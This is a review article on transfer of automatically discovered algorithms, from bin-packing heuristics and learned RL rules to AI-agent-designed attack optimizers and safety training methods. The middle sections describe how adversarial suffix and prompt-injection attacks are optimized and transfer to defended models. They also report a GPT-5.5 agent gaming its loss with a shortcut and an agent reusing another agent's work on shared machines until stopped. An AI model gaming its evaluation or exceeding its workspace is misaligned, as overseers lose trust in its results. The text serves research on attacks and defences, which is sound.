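| Tasks used for tuning | Known fields, search datasets | Known fields, held-out datasets | New fields, held-out datasets |
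|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 955 | 965 | 983 |
| 5 | 1063 | 978 | 994 |
| 10 | 935 | 991 | 1000 |
| 30 | 1047 | 1067 | 1024 |

Every version had the same number of updates, so the main difference was the variety of tasks. On held-out datasets, more tasks gave better results in both known and new fields. The effect in new fields is weak. The instructions from 30 tasks would beat those from one task about 56% of the time, and the confidence intervals overlap. Ratings on the search datasets show no trend with the number of tasks and were highest for five tasks. The result is still relevant to the later experiments in which agents developed safety training on a single benchmark.

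### A learning rule discovered from many games

Google DeepMind searched on a broad set of tasks at a much larger scale to discover a rule for reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error. People normally write the equations that determine how the agent changes after each experience, but *disco rl* (Oh, Kemaev and colleagues, 2025) replaced them with a neural network. The network starts out random, and many agents, each in its own game, use it to update themselves. The search measures how well they play and calculates how to adjust the network so that they would play better. After many rounds, the network stays fixed, and new agents can use it to learn other games.

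The first version, Disco57, came from 57 Atari games. Oh and colleagues tested it on two other collections, ProcGen and DMLab-30, then added both to the training games to produce Disco103. They tested both versions on three further games, Crafter, NetHack and Sokoban. They report that the discovered rules matched or beat the best existing methods on several benchmarks, and that performance rose with the total amount of experience and with the number, diversity and complexity of the training environments. Disco103's training games were more numerous, more varied and harder than Disco57's, so we can't tell from comparing the two which of these changes helped.

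Later tests of Disco103 with small networks gave mixed results. *GREMLIN* (Gaspard, 2026) compared it with DQN, a standard human-designed algorithm, on six tasks. Disco103 scored higher on two Atari games, Q*bert (874 against 409) and Seaquest (441 against 389), and lower on the other four tasks, including Breakout, where it averaged 1.6 points against DQN's 9.2. Breakout is one of the 57 Atari games, so the low score wasn't due to an unfamiliar game. But the agents read the console's memory instead of the screen, and they trained for 4 million steps, far fewer than in DeepMind's own tests. Gaspard also used the same learning rate for Disco103 throughout, which may not have suited such small networks.

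Luo (2026), in *Self-discovering RL in the Era of Experience*, found that the ranking of Disco103 and DQN depended on the task. On a ball-catching game that never restarts, Disco103 scored 0.94 and DQN 0.77, but on a tracking task DQN led 0.96 to 0.73. Luo also reversed the controls partway through training and measured how well each algorithm recovered. Disco103 led by 0.52, but DQN led by 0.09 when both could store the same amount of past experience.

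Gaspard also trained a new rule on 16 games that random neural networks generated. On four new games from the same generator, agents using this rule closed 96% of the gap between random play and DQN. They scored below DQN on all six human-designed tasks, for example 47 against 188 on a moon-landing task. The training games may have been too similar to one another, or the training too short, at 225 million steps compared with about 34 billion for Disco57. Gaspard suggests comparing a fixed set of games with a constant supply of new ones at equal training length, which would separate the two explanations.

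### Harder instances

Randomly chosen tasks can miss rare failures. A search can instead look for instances on which an algorithm does badly and add them to the benchmark. In *Robust Heuristic Algorithm Design with LLMs*, Karimi, Rouhana and colleagues (2025) did this for routing traffic through a computer network. They started from a Microsoft heuristic that sends small demands along their shortest paths and routes the rest optimally. This heuristic does badly when the small demands fill links that a few large demands need.

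The Robusta system first runs an analysis program that compares the heuristic with optimal routing and finds the regions of inputs where the gap is largest. A language model then describes what goes wrong in each region and suggests improvements, and a search like FunSearch's writes a separate heuristic for each region. An operator can use the heuristic for the region the current traffic belongs to, or run several and keep the best result.

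On a network with 20 nodes, Robusta's largest gap over 1,500 held-out inputs was 0.5% of the original heuristic's largest gap, while FunSearch's was 14%. Robusta's average gap was also smaller, at 0.01% against 2.07%, so protecting against bad cases didn't reduce average performance.

The difficult inputs were those on which the original heuristic fails. Karimi and colleagues reused them throughout because the analysis program needs a mathematical model of a heuristic, and language models couldn't supply one for the new programs. The new heuristics may therefore have weaknesses that this test missed. On a network with 196 nodes, a heuristic developed on a smaller network reduced the worst gap only from 46% to 27%.

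RAISE, the system in which Liu and colleagues tested the narrowly trained packing rules described earlier, keeps looking for new weaknesses as its rules change. Its aim is to find the heuristic

h* = argmax over h of min over s′ ∈ B(S, ε) of score(h, s′),

where S is the set of starting instances and B(S, ε) contains every instance within distance ε of one of them. The heuristic should do as well as possible on the worst of these nearby instances.

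For bin packing, RAISE starts from five Weibull lists and has a language model write new rules, as EoH does. Every five rounds, it takes the best rule and looks for item sizes that make the rule waste the most bins. It does this without a language model, by mixing nine basic distributions, such as mostly small items or two separate peaks, and pulling the mixture back if it moves further than ε from the nearest starting list. RAISE then adds a list with these item sizes to the benchmark and rescores all the rules. In practice it selects rules by their average score over the collected lists, because selecting by the worst list alone could be unstable.

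On lists of 5,000 items from the five other distributions, RAISE's rule averaged 1.67% excess bins, compared with 1.95% for Best Fit and 4.78% for the EoH rule. RAISE's rule clearly beat Best Fit on lognormal items (1.25% against 1.91%) and triangular ones (1.92% against 3.01%), but did slightly worse on the other three distributions. On lists of 1,000 items, Best Fit had the lower average for three of the four bin sizes.

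These results depend on ε. Liu and colleagues tried four values, which gave averages of 2.86%, 1.67%, 2.02% and 1.93%, and used the second for their main comparison. Two of the four did worse than Best Fit. The reported comparison of values uses the test lists, so some of the best value's lead may come from selecting it on the same lists used to score it.

The search for bad lists seems to help, since average excess over all list and bin sizes rose from 1.95% to 3.60% without it. The value of the distance limit is less clear, because two versions that let the search go beyond it gave very different averages, 2.01% and 5.96%. On job-shop scheduling and vehicle routing, RAISE's average results were at most about 1% better than EoH's, and marginally worse with the largest fleet of vehicles.

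### Several heuristics and a choice among them

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *EoH-S*, search for a set of ten heuristics instead of one. If f_i(h) is the cost of heuristic h on instance i, the score of a set H on m instances is

F(H) = (1/m) Σ min over h ∈ H of f_i(h).

Only the best heuristic counts on each instance, so one that is poor on average can still be worth keeping if it does well where the others fail. The search often shows the language model two heuristics whose results differ most from instance to instance and prompts it for one that differs from both. It then pools the old and new heuristics, keeps the one with the best average, and repeatedly adds the one that lowers F the most. For a set of ten heuristics, this procedure achieves at least 59% of the largest possible improvement over the best single heuristic in the pool.

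In the main comparison, EoH-S, EoH, FunSearch and ReEvo each tried 2,000 programs on the same instances. On the TSPLIB maps for the travelling salesman problem, ReEvo's best heuristic had an average gap of 22.0%, compared with 16.5% for its ten best together and 9.3% for the EoH-S set. Part of the gain therefore comes from having ten heuristics, and more comes from choosing them to complement one another. On four of five standard bin-packing collections, the benefit over the other systems' ten best rules was much smaller, at half a percentage point or less.

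These scores assume that the user always picks the best of the ten. In the travelling salesman problem, the user can run all ten heuristics and keep the shortest tour, which takes about ten times as much computation. In online bin packing this is impossible, because every placement is final. The user then needs a selector, whose errors can cancel the benefit of a larger portfolio, as in the earlier experiments with CPLEX. In the RAISE comparison, the best single rule from EoH-S averaged 1.83%, only slightly better than Best Fit.

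*LLM-Driven Instance-Specific Heuristic Generation and Selection* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) includes the selector. It divides bin packing into 4,500 subclasses by number of items, size distribution, order of arrival, bin capacity and average item size. For each of 3,150 subclasses, a search like EoH's produces a rule, then tries the rules of the 20 most similar subclasses and keeps the best. For a new instance, the system finds the most similar subclasses, and a language model or a small neural network picks one of their rules. The table shows average gaps for bin packing and vehicle routing on subclasses that the search had not used.

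| Method | Bin packing | Vehicle routing |
|---|---|---|
| Hand-made heuristic | 10.85% | 18.92% |
| One EoH heuristic | 10.84% | 5.36% |
| Many rules, no exchange between subclasses | 7.03% | 8.89% |
| Many rules with exchange, random choice among the nearest | 4.95% | 4.69% |
| The same, language model chooses | 4.78% | 4.38% |
| The same, neural network chooses | 4.62% | 4.39% |

Once the system has narrowed the choice to similar subclasses, a random pick does nearly as well as an elaborate selector. Exchanging rules matters much more. Without it, the specialized routing heuristics did worse than the single EoH heuristic, so a separate search on each narrow class doesn't guarantee good specialists. The test subclasses are new combinations of features that the researchers had listed in advance, so the results don't show how the system would handle instances with features not on that list.

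### Specialists, generalists and their costs

*EoH-S* compares a specialist bin-packing rule with a generalist one. The original EoH rule, the specialist, came from a search on five Weibull lists of 5,000 items. For the generalist, Liu and colleagues ran EoH again on 128 Weibull lists of 200 to 2,000 items. The table gives excess bins.

| Lists | Best Fit | EoH, five long lists | EoH, 128 shorter lists | EoH-S, best of ten |
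|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200–500 items | 6.3% | 12.2% | 6.2% | 5.2% |
| 1,000–2,000 items | 3.7% | 7.5% | 3.7% | 3.1% |
| 5,000 items, larger bins | 1.6% | 0.4% | 1.8% | 0.3% |
| 10,000 items, larger bins | 1.5% | 0.4% | 1.7% | 0.1% |

The specialist is excellent on long lists but about twice as wasteful as Best Fit on short ones. The generalist performs about as well as Best Fit on all of them, so the broader search removed both the specialist's weakness and its advantage. The two searches may also have differed in other ways, and most of the 128 lists were much shorter than the long test lists. If a user's lists all have either 200–500 or 5,000 items and each list counts equally, the specialist is the better choice when fewer than about 19% are short.

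RAISE's results show a similar trade-off. The narrowly trained ReEvo rule had little more than half the excess of RAISE's rule on lognormal items, but more than twice as much on average over all five distributions. Robusta avoided this trade-off by using several specialists, but this made its search more complicated.

Some of the comparisons also gave the broader method more computing. The next table shows which parts of the search budget were equal.

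| Comparison | Equal | Unequal |
|---|---|---|
| DiscoGen instructions, 1 to 30 tasks | 30 updates | Running time of the tasks |
| Robusta and FunSearch | 50 search steps | Robusta's analysis, extra model calls and separate regional searches |
| RAISE and EoH | 1,000 model calls | About 17,900 packing runs against 5,000 |
| EoH-S and the ten best rules of EoH | 2,000 programs, same instances | – |
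| Subclass rules and one EoH rule | At most 800 model calls per search | 3,150 searches against one, with different language models |

The EoH-S comparison is the most even. For RAISE, the extra packing runs take little compute because they need no language model, and the estimated model cost was about $1.80 for either system. The comparison for subclass rules is the least even. The system could make up to 800 calls for each of 3,150 subclasses, or about 2.5 million in total, against 800 for EoH. Zhang and colleagues used a smaller and cheaper model for these calls, but each search took almost three hours, so running them all one after another would take about a year. That much computation makes sense only for someone with very many instances to solve.

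Even with more computing, researchers still have to guess what problems the algorithm will face. Goldie and colleagues had to sample a field before sampling a task, because otherwise nearly every DiscoGen task would have come from one field. The 128 bin-packing lists for EoH-S varied in length, but all had Weibull item sizes. MoH, another system in the RAISE comparison, searched on two kinds of packing task, yet its published rule still averaged 3.86% excess on the five new distributions, about twice that of Best Fit. RAISE doesn't need a list of future distributions, but its user must still choose ε, in effect guessing how far future instances will differ from current ones.

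## Attack algorithms found by AI agents

An attack on one language model can be reused on another in two ways. Someone can copy a single input, such as text that made the first model follow a hidden instruction. Or they can rerun the algorithm that found the input, this time on the new model, which produces a different input. People say that an attack "transfers" in both cases, but the evidence for the two is very different.

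An attack algorithm M takes a model p and a target text t that the attacker wants p to output, and returns an input x = M(p, t). Input transfer means that M(p₁, t), an input found using model p₁, also makes another model p₂ output t. Algorithm transfer means that M, though developed only on p₁, can be run on p₂ to find an input M(p₂, t) that works there. In bin packing, x corresponds to the packing of one list and M to the packing rule. The rule may work on a new list even though the old packing is usually useless for it.

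### Single inputs on other models

The best-known early claim of input transfer came from *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (2023), which reported that inputs optimized on a few open models also worked on commercial ones. However, the inputs could overfit. Their success on other models rose during the first half of the optimization and then fell, while their score on the source models was still improving. Overtuned settings show the same pattern.

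Meade, Patel and Reddy (2024), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal*, tested adversarial triggers on 13 open models and found that they transferred inconsistently between models. Models trained on comparisons between better and worse answers were extremely hard to attack, even with triggers optimized directly on them. Models trained only on example answers were much easier to attack, and most triggers found on them also worked for new requests to the same model.

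*Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models* (2025) distinguishes intra-model transfer, where an attack works on new requests to the same model, from inter-model transfer, where it works on another model. In recent experiments, intra-model transfer has been much more reliable. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr, 2026) studies prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an AI agent reads, such as an email. Inputs optimized on several tasks worked on new tasks, even in other domains. But inputs optimized on small open models did not work on GPT-5. When Hofer and colleagues ran an automated search on GPT-5 itself, about 5% of the resulting attacks succeeded. In their main comparison, the inputs transferred from the small models came from a different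 kind of search, so the difference isn't due only to rerunning the search on GPT-5.

How well an attack transfers depends a great deal on the model it was developed against. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports a public contest in which 464 people attacked 13 models by hand. The organizers then reran 2,679 of the successful inputs on all 13 models and two others. Success rates ranged from 2.5% on Claude Opus 4.5 to 53% on Qwen3 VL. The 44 inputs that had succeeded against Opus worked 44% to 81% of the time on the other models, whereas none of those that had succeeded against Qwen3 VL worked on Opus.

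Even the 2.5% overstates transfer to Opus. Dziemian and colleagues included each input's original model in the reruns, so at least 22 of the roughly 67 successes were inputs that people had originally found on Opus. Contestants could also adapt an input that worked on one model for others, which makes the inputs look more transferable than if people had written each one for a single model. On current evidence, inputs often transfer from well-defended models to weaker ones, but rarely in the other direction.

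A trained attacker, a language model that writes new inputs for each target, can also transfer. *Climbing the Hill* (2026) trained one against a single leading model and found that it also worked on models it had not trained against, including GPT-6-Luna. If the attacker's success rate on a new model is low but above zero, it can be trained further against that model. Transferring an attacker is closer to transferring an algorithm, because the attacker doesn't depend on any particular input.

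### Earlier automated attack design

Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, leading researchers in the field, concluded in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) that attacks designed for a specific defence "cannot" be automated. They had broken 13 published defences of image classifiers by hand, and no single strategy would have broken all 13. The designers of those defences had already tested them against such attacks, but not well enough.

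A year later, Yao, Bielik and colleagues (2021), in *Automated Discovery of Adaptive Attacks on Adversarial Defenses*, automated part of the work. They collected reusable parts of published attacks and had a program search for the best combination against each of 24 defences. They compared the results with AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks that researchers used as a standard test. Against ten of the defences, the search found attacks that fooled the classifier on 3.0% to 50.8% more images than AutoAttack did. Against the other 14, its attacks were about as strong as AutoAttack or slightly stronger.

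The search procedure carried over from one defence to the next, but the program designed a new attack each time. Yao and colleagues therefore didn't test whether an attack algorithm found for one defence would work on another. They also thought that automation couldn't yet produce truly new attacks, and left human experts to invent new parts.

### Searching on random targets

*Claudini* (2026) used AI agents to design attack algorithms, then tested the algorithms on a model outside the search. The researchers gave an agent 33 published attack algorithms with their scores, and a script that scored any new algorithm under a fixed computing budget. The agent repeatedly rewrote the optimizer that searches for attack inputs, rather than writing the inputs itself. This loop resembles the one Karpathy used to improve *nanochat*.

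The search used a harmless task, which was to find an input that makes a model output a short string of random tokens. Because random strings have no meaning to exploit, the researchers expected improvements in the score to come from better optimization. The main search used Claude Opus 4.6 as the agent and ran 100 experiments with five target strings. It moved from Qwen-2.5-7B to Llama-2-7B and then to Gemma-7B whenever progress stalled, to encourage improvements that work on more than one model.

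The score is a loss based on the probability that the model gives to the target. A loss of 0 means the model is certain to output the target. If the reported figures are averages per token, as their size suggests, a loss of 0.26 means a typical probability of 77% per target token, and a loss of 2.45 means 9%.

For comparison, the researchers tuned 25 of the published algorithms with Optuna, a standard hyperparameter tuner, giving each 100 trials on Qwen-2.5-7B, or 2,500 in total, although the agent could also learn from the published algorithms' earlier results. The table includes searches by three other agents. Its first two columns give losses on Qwen-2.5-7B, and the last gives success rates on a 70-billion-parameter model that none of the searches used.

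| Algorithm from | Loss on search targets | Loss on new targets | Success on the 70B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.12 | 0.26 | 100% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 0.28 | 0.24 | 100% |
| GPT-5.5, shortcut | 0.09 | 0.04 | below 82% |
| GPT-5.5, best without shortcut | 1.06 | 2.10 | 92% |
| GLM-5.1 | 1.89 | 3.64 | – |
| Tuned baseline | 1.70 | 2.45 | 82% |

The 82% is the best result any tuned algorithm achieved on the 70B model, and that algorithm may not be the one whose losses appear in the same row.

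Before tuning, the baseline had a loss of 3.78 on the search targets and 4.02 on new ones. Tuning reduced the loss by 2.08 on the search targets and 1.57 on new ones, so about three-quarters of the improvement carried over. The Opus agent's algorithm reduced the untuned baseline's loss by 3.66 on the search targets and 3.76 on new ones, so all of its improvement carried over. In the tuner's runs, the loss on the search targets kept falling after the loss on new targets had levelled off, which is ordinary overfitting.

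### An unfamiliar model and a different task

The 70B model was Meta-SecAlign-70B, which its developers had trained to resist prompt injection. It is based on Llama 3.3, a later generation than the Llama model used in the search. The task was different too. In each of 50 cases, a user gave the model a harmless instruction, and the attacker tried to make it output a fixed word instead. The researchers reran each algorithm on this model for each case. The Opus agent's algorithm succeeded in all 50 cases and the best tuned baseline in 41.

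The gap between 100% and 82% is unlikely to be due to chance. If both algorithms were tested on the same 50 cases, their results differed on nine, and the agent's algorithm succeeded on all nine. Two equally good algorithms would produce a result this one-sided about 0.4% of the time. With only 50 cases, however, the true success rate of the agent's algorithm could be as low as about 93%. The top score could also be somewhat inflated because the researchers tried several of the agents' algorithms. But the Kimi agent's algorithm also reached 100%, and the 82% was likewise the best of several results.

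The agents' algorithms also beat the best tuned baseline on a smaller, 8-billion-parameter version of Meta-SecAlign. The Kimi agent's algorithm succeeded in 92% of cases and the Opus agent's in 84%.

Rerunning an algorithm makes transfer easier because the optimization adapts each input to the new model, while a copied input stays the same. Herrmann and Pallez's packing rule similarly worked on new distributions after they chose new thresholds for each. The 100% result therefore means that the algorithm found a separate input for each of the 50 cases. It is not evidence that any of those inputs would work on another model.

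### The shortcut with the best score

Within eight attempts, the GPT-5.5 agent found that it could lower the loss by exploiting the setup of the random-target task, which required no improvement to the optimizer. The resulting algorithm had the lowest loss in the table on both the targets used in the search and new ones, but it did worse than the tuned baseline on the 70B model.

The shortcut works for any random target, unlike a benchmark fingerprint, which favours the particular cases measured. The test on new targets therefore couldn't expose it, and using more random targets wouldn't have helped. The researchers recognized the shortcut, told the agent not to pursue it and left it out of the main comparison. A fully automatic loop that kept the algorithm with the lowest loss would have chosen this one, even if it had measured the loss on new targets. Only the change of task showed that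 the algorithm was a poor general attack.

The loss was also only a rough guide among algorithms that did not use the shortcut. GPT-5.5's best such algorithm had a loss of 2.10 on new targets, not much better than the tuned baseline's 2.45, yet the agent's best result on the 70B model was 92%. The random-target task is a proxy task in the earlier sense, because searches that used it found better algorithms, but it ranked the top algorithms wrongly when a shortcut was available.

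### Uneven results across models

The advantage of the Opus agent's algorithm varied considerably between models, even among those used in the search. The researchers measured losses on new random targets for five small models, two of which the search had not used. In the table below, the third column shows results for the tuned algorithm with the best average, and the last column shows results for the best tuned algorithm on each model, chosen after seeing the results.

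| Model | Used in the search | Agent's algorithm | Best tuned algorithm on average | Best tuned algorithm for this model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | yes | 0.27 | 2.24 | 2.24 |
| Llama-2-7B | yes | 4.49 | 3.16 | 3.05 |
| Gemma-7B | yes | 2.33 | 3.27 | 2.44 |
| Gemma-2-2B | no | 1.41 | 1.86 | 0.87 |
| Llama-3-8B | no | 0.77 | 2.01 | 2.01 |
| Average | | 1.85 | 2.51 | 2.12 |

The agent's algorithm did worst on Llama-2-7B, although 44 of the 100 experiments had used that model. Several published algorithms did better there without any tuning. Compared with the tuned algorithm that was best on average, the agent's algorithm closed 88% of the headroom on Qwen-2.5-7B, 62% on Llama-3-8B and 24% on Gemma-2-2B. So its advantage extended to both new models, but the size was hard to predict. On Gemma-2-2B, one published algorithm had a loss of 0.27 with its original settings, far better than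 the agent's 1.41.

Settings tuned on one model can transfer badly to others. For that same published algorithm, Optuna lowered the loss on Qwen-2.5-7B from 8.62 to 5.24, but the tuned settings made the algorithm worse on all four other models. On Llama-2-7B, the loss rose from 6.63 to 10.89. Optuna tuned the published algorithms only on Qwen-2.5-7B, while the agent used three models, so part of the agent's advantage on other models may come from searching on more models. Tuning the published algorithms on the same three models would have given a fairer comparison.

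Three models is a small sample, and all three had about 7 billion parameters. The success on Meta-SecAlign-70B is strong evidence, but only for one large model with one kind of defence. The weak result on Llama-2-7B means success on other models isn't assured.

### Mostly recombined ideas

The agents depended heavily on earlier human work. In another experiment, the researchers gave two agents only one published algorithm instead of the full library, though the agents could still search the internet. The Opus agent's best loss on the search targets was 2.12, compared with 0.12 with the full library, and the GPT-5.5 agent's was 6.03, compared with 1.06. Both were worse than the tuned baseline's 1.70. The GPT-5.5 agent also found that another agent was working on the same computers, and it tried to build on that agent's solutions. The researchers stopped it and restarted it from an earlier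 point.

Most of the progress came from combining parts of published algorithms and adjusting their settings, and new ideas were rare. The Opus and Kimi agents, working separately, found essentially the same algorithm with different settings. This makes it less likely that either found it by luck, although both had started from the same library. *Claudini* suggests that the shared design may be a local optimum, which small changes don't improve even though a very different design might be better.

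Yao and colleagues had automated something similar five years earlier, but here the agents wrote free-form code, and the best result worked on a new model without a new search. *Claudini* suggests that the setup may have limited the agents' originality, because they could learn only from complete attack runs, whereas a human researcher would also test half-formed ideas and examine why they fail. In the paper's other experiment, on a safety filter, the agents' algorithms again beat the published ones on requests that were not used in the search.

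### What the attacker needs

All of these algorithms need access to the target model's internals, so an attacker can run them on a model whose weights are public but not on one available only through a company's interface. The attacker must also repeat the optimization for each new case, which takes far more computing than pasting in a known input. The researchers see limited potential for serious misuse because the algorithms need this access and are not dramatically stronger than earlier attacks.

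The tests on Meta-SecAlign also gave the model token IDs directly instead of text. Some of these inputs would become different tokens if they were converted to text and tokenized again, so an attacker who can submit only text might succeed less often than the reported 100%.

Another team has since found one of the agents' algorithms useful as a starting point. *Heads of Security* (2026) proposes a new defence against prompt injection and reports an attack on a model protected by it, which GPT-5.6 Sol developed using the library from *Claudini*. The attack that eventually succeeded was descended from the Kimi agent's algorithm, but GPT-5.6 Sol had to keep developing that algorithm for the new defence. The team fixed the success test, the computing budget and the six development cases so that the agent couldn't gain by changing them. It also hid a separate set of 100 test cases from the agent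 and used them only once, after choosing the final attack.

### Exercises and real defences

The agents in *Claudini* had working code, a library and a scoring script from the start. Attacking a published defence often means first getting someone else's research code to run. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2025) measured how much harder this makes the task. The benchmark contains 51 implementations of image-classifier defences from real research projects and 24 from a self-study course, which rewrote published defences to make them easy to analyse. For each implementation, an agent has to alter 1,000 images slightly, and the defence counts as broken if the classifier's accuracy falls below half its original value.

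| Agent | Exercise-style defences broken | Real defences broken |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 75% | 13% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 79% | 30% |
| Best combination of agents | 87% | 37% |

The two Claude models did almost equally well on the exercises, but Opus 4 broke more than twice as many real defences. In an earlier round of tests, Claude 3.7 Sonnet broke 54% of the exercises, far fewer than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but it broke 21% of the real defences, the best result at the time. Scores on the exercises are therefore a poor guide for choosing an agent to attack real systems.

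Most of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's failures on real defences came before the attack itself. It failed on 40 of the 51, and in 29 of those it never got the code into a form that an attack could use. None of the agents in that round broke any of the 16 defences written for an outdated version of TensorFlow, a machine-learning library, because they kept calling functions that this version doesn't have. Without those 16, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's success rate on real defences would have been 31%, still well below its 54% on the exercises.

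Some of the defences already had published attacks, which the models might have seen in training. Carlini and colleagues doubted that this helped much, because even giving an agent the paper describing the attack did not significantly improve its success rate. A more capable agent could make better use of such a paper. These scores date from 2025, and agents have since become much better at working with unfamiliar code, so current models would probably succeed more often against real defences.

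## Safety methods found by AI agents

Safety methods are harder to judge than attacks. An attack succeeds if the model produces the target output, whereas a safety method should improve the model's behaviour in every situation that users create, and benchmarks contain only a few of these. In two studies from 2026, researchers at Anthropic, which develops Claude, had Claude agents search for safety methods, then tested the best ones on other data and models.

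### A weak teacher and a strong student

In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues studied how to supervise a model more capable than its supervisor, a problem people may face with future AI systems. In their experiment, a small language model stood in for the human supervisor. It labeled training examples, often wrongly, and a stronger model learned from those labels. Ideally, the stronger model would perform as well as if all the labels had been correct.

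The measure of success is the performance gap recovered (PGR):

PGR = (student − teacher) / (ceiling − teacher).

The ceiling here is the score the strong model reaches when it trains on correct labels. If the teacher scores 60%, the student scores 75% and the ceiling is 80%, the PGR is 15/20, or 0.75. PGR is calculated the same way as headroom closed, but uses the teacher's score as the baseline and the ceiling instead of a perfect score.

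The teacher had 0.5 billion parameters and the student 4 billion, and the task was to choose the better of two chat replies. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four published methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. Nine Claude Opus 4.6 agents, which shared their code and findings, reached 0.97 in five days and cost about $18,000.

The 0.97 score comes from the benchmark used in the search. The agents couldn't see the correct test labels, but they could submit predictions for scoring as often as they liked. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that this in effect turned the test set into a validation set.

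For a stricter test, the researchers applied two of the agents' ideas to new tasks, judging whether mathematics solutions and computer programs were correct. They let themselves retune the settings but not add or remove any part of either method. According to Anthropic's summary of the study, *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), the best idea scored 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on code, where it about doubled the human-tuned result. Its gain over the human-tuned methods on code was about a third of its gain on chat.

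The second idea reached 0.75 on mathematics but worsened results on code. It depended heavily on the strong model's judgements before training, which were much less accurate on code than on mathematics.

### The trial on a production model

Wen and colleagues also tried one idea on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's production training system and a different set of chat comparisons. The best version gained 0.5 points on held-out data, which was within the noise.

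Accounts differ on which method was tested in production. The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task* reports that it was the winning method, and Anthropic also calls it the agents' most effective method. But the more detailed research post by Wen and colleagues names a method with a PGR of 0.78 on the chat data, far below the winner's 0.97. They report no production trial of the winner, so the result is weak evidence about whether the best method would have transferred.

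The tested method corrects the teacher's labels before the student learns from them. It first has the untrained strong model pick the better of two replies, using several prompts and showing the replies in both orders. It uses these choices to estimate how often the teacher's labels are wrong on different kinds of example. It then combines the teacher's label with the strong model's choice using Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence. After the student has trained on the corrected labels, the method uses the student's predictions to help correct the labels again.

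On the production data, the strong model's preferences between replies were too weak to correct the labels much. Wen and colleagues suspect that they asked for these preferences badly. They had the model answer with a single token, A or B, and didn't try letting it reason first. The second idea had failed on code for a similar reason, since it also needed good judgements from the untrained model.

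The trial changed the model, the data and the training system at once, so it can't show whether the larger scale caused the failure. A gain within the noise could also be real but small. Wen and colleagues conclude that the agents' ideas tend to exploit features of particular datasets and models, and they recommend searching on several datasets.

### Ten failures and several benchmarks

In the second study, the agents did search on several benchmarks. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, assigned each of ten kinds of misbehaviour to a team of five agents running Claude Opus 4.8. The ten kinds included sycophancy (agreeing with a user who is wrong), hallucination (making claims that a source doesn't support) and compliance with jailbreaks (harmful requests worded to get past a model's safety training).

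Each method was a program that trained a small open model, with 2 to 7 billion parameters, for about half an hour on one chip. The agents knew the model's starting scores and the names of the three to five benchmarks for the failure they were working on, but never saw the test questions. They weren't allowed to train the model on text from a stronger model, so they couldn't copy Claude's behaviour into it. Most teams tried between 150 and 220 methods in up to 48 hours.

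The score on each benchmark is the share of headroom closed, with the untrained model as the baseline. The search maximizes the geometric mean of these scores, which is the nth root of the product of n scores. If a method closes 90% of the headroom on two benchmarks and 1% on a third, its ordinary average is 60%, but its geometric mean is only 20%. If one benchmark doesn't improve at all, the geometric mean is zero. A method therefore gains little by exploiting the quirks of one benchmark.

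Every method also had to pass a capability check on samples from three benchmarks: MMLU (general knowledge), GSM8K (school mathematics) and IFEval (following instructions). A method failed if the trained model's 95% confidence interval on any benchmark was entirely below the untrained model's interval. With 200 or 300 questions per test, this check detects only drops of more than about 11 to 13 points.

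Many of the reported methods came close to that limit. IFEval scores fell for all ten, and for five of them by 9.5 to 12 points. Any one drop could be due to chance, but it is unlikely that all ten were, so the methods probably made the models worse at following instructions. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the check rules out only a collapse in capability.

In the winning method for deception, the agents tried to avoid such side effects. The target model knew many facts but would contradict them under pressure, for example if the user offered a tip for a pleasing answer. The method records the model's answers without pressure, then trains it to give the same answers under pressure. This training alone could teach the model to ignore any text added to a question, including legitimate instructions. The method therefore includes pairs of prompts that differ only in whether a statement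 is true or false. The model has to correct the false statement and continue normally from the true one.

The best idea from a human researcher for this failure was also to train the model on its own unpressured answers. Chen and colleagues collected 30 ideas from 28 safety researchers, who had up to eight hours for each idea. The ideas covered seven of the ten failures. On deception, the human ideas closed 20% of the headroom on average, while the agents' best method closed 82%. That compares an average with a maximum; according to Anthropic, the agents' best method was 20% better than the best human proposal.

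The agents beat the best human idea on all seven failures, after 6.4 hours on average. Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison, because the humans couldn't test and revise their ideas and the agents' result is the best of about 150 noisy scores. The comparison also covers only the benchmarks used in the search, so it doesn't show whether the agents' advantage over human ideas transfers.

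### New benchmarks, audits and larger models

The table shows how much headroom the winning methods closed on the search benchmarks, as reported in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, another version of the paper. It also describes the unseen benchmark for each failure and the size of a second model the researchers tried the method on.

| Failure | Headroom closed in the search | Unseen benchmark | Size of second model |
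|---|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | 96% | Choices in text adventures | 2 times |
| Deception | 82% | Other incentives to deceive | 4.5 times |
| Prompt injection | 79% | Agents that use tools | 2 times |
| Jailbreaks | 67% | Another family of jailbreaks | 1.8 times |
| Social bias | 60% | Stories about two people | 2 times |
| Privacy violation | 57% | Cases under EU privacy law | 3.7 times |
| Power seeking | 41% | Other games from a search benchmark | 4.7 times |
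| Hallucination | 40% | Checking summaries | 2.7 times |
| Concealing uncertainty | 39% | Science questions | 2 times |
| Sycophancy | 26% | Questions with false premises | 2 times |

For all ten failures, the method with the highest search score also beat the untrained model on the unseen benchmark. This is good evidence of transfer, but the untrained model is an easy baseline. The unseen benchmarks also differ in how closely they resemble the ones used in the search. The one for power seeking contains additional games of the same kind, while the one for prompt injection has a different format.

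Chen and colleagues deliberately chose unseen benchmarks that test the same cause of failure as the benchmark used in the search. For example, a model may lie because a user pressures it or because it was instructed to. The deception benchmarks all test lying under pressure, so the study doesn't show whether the method would reduce lying on instruction.

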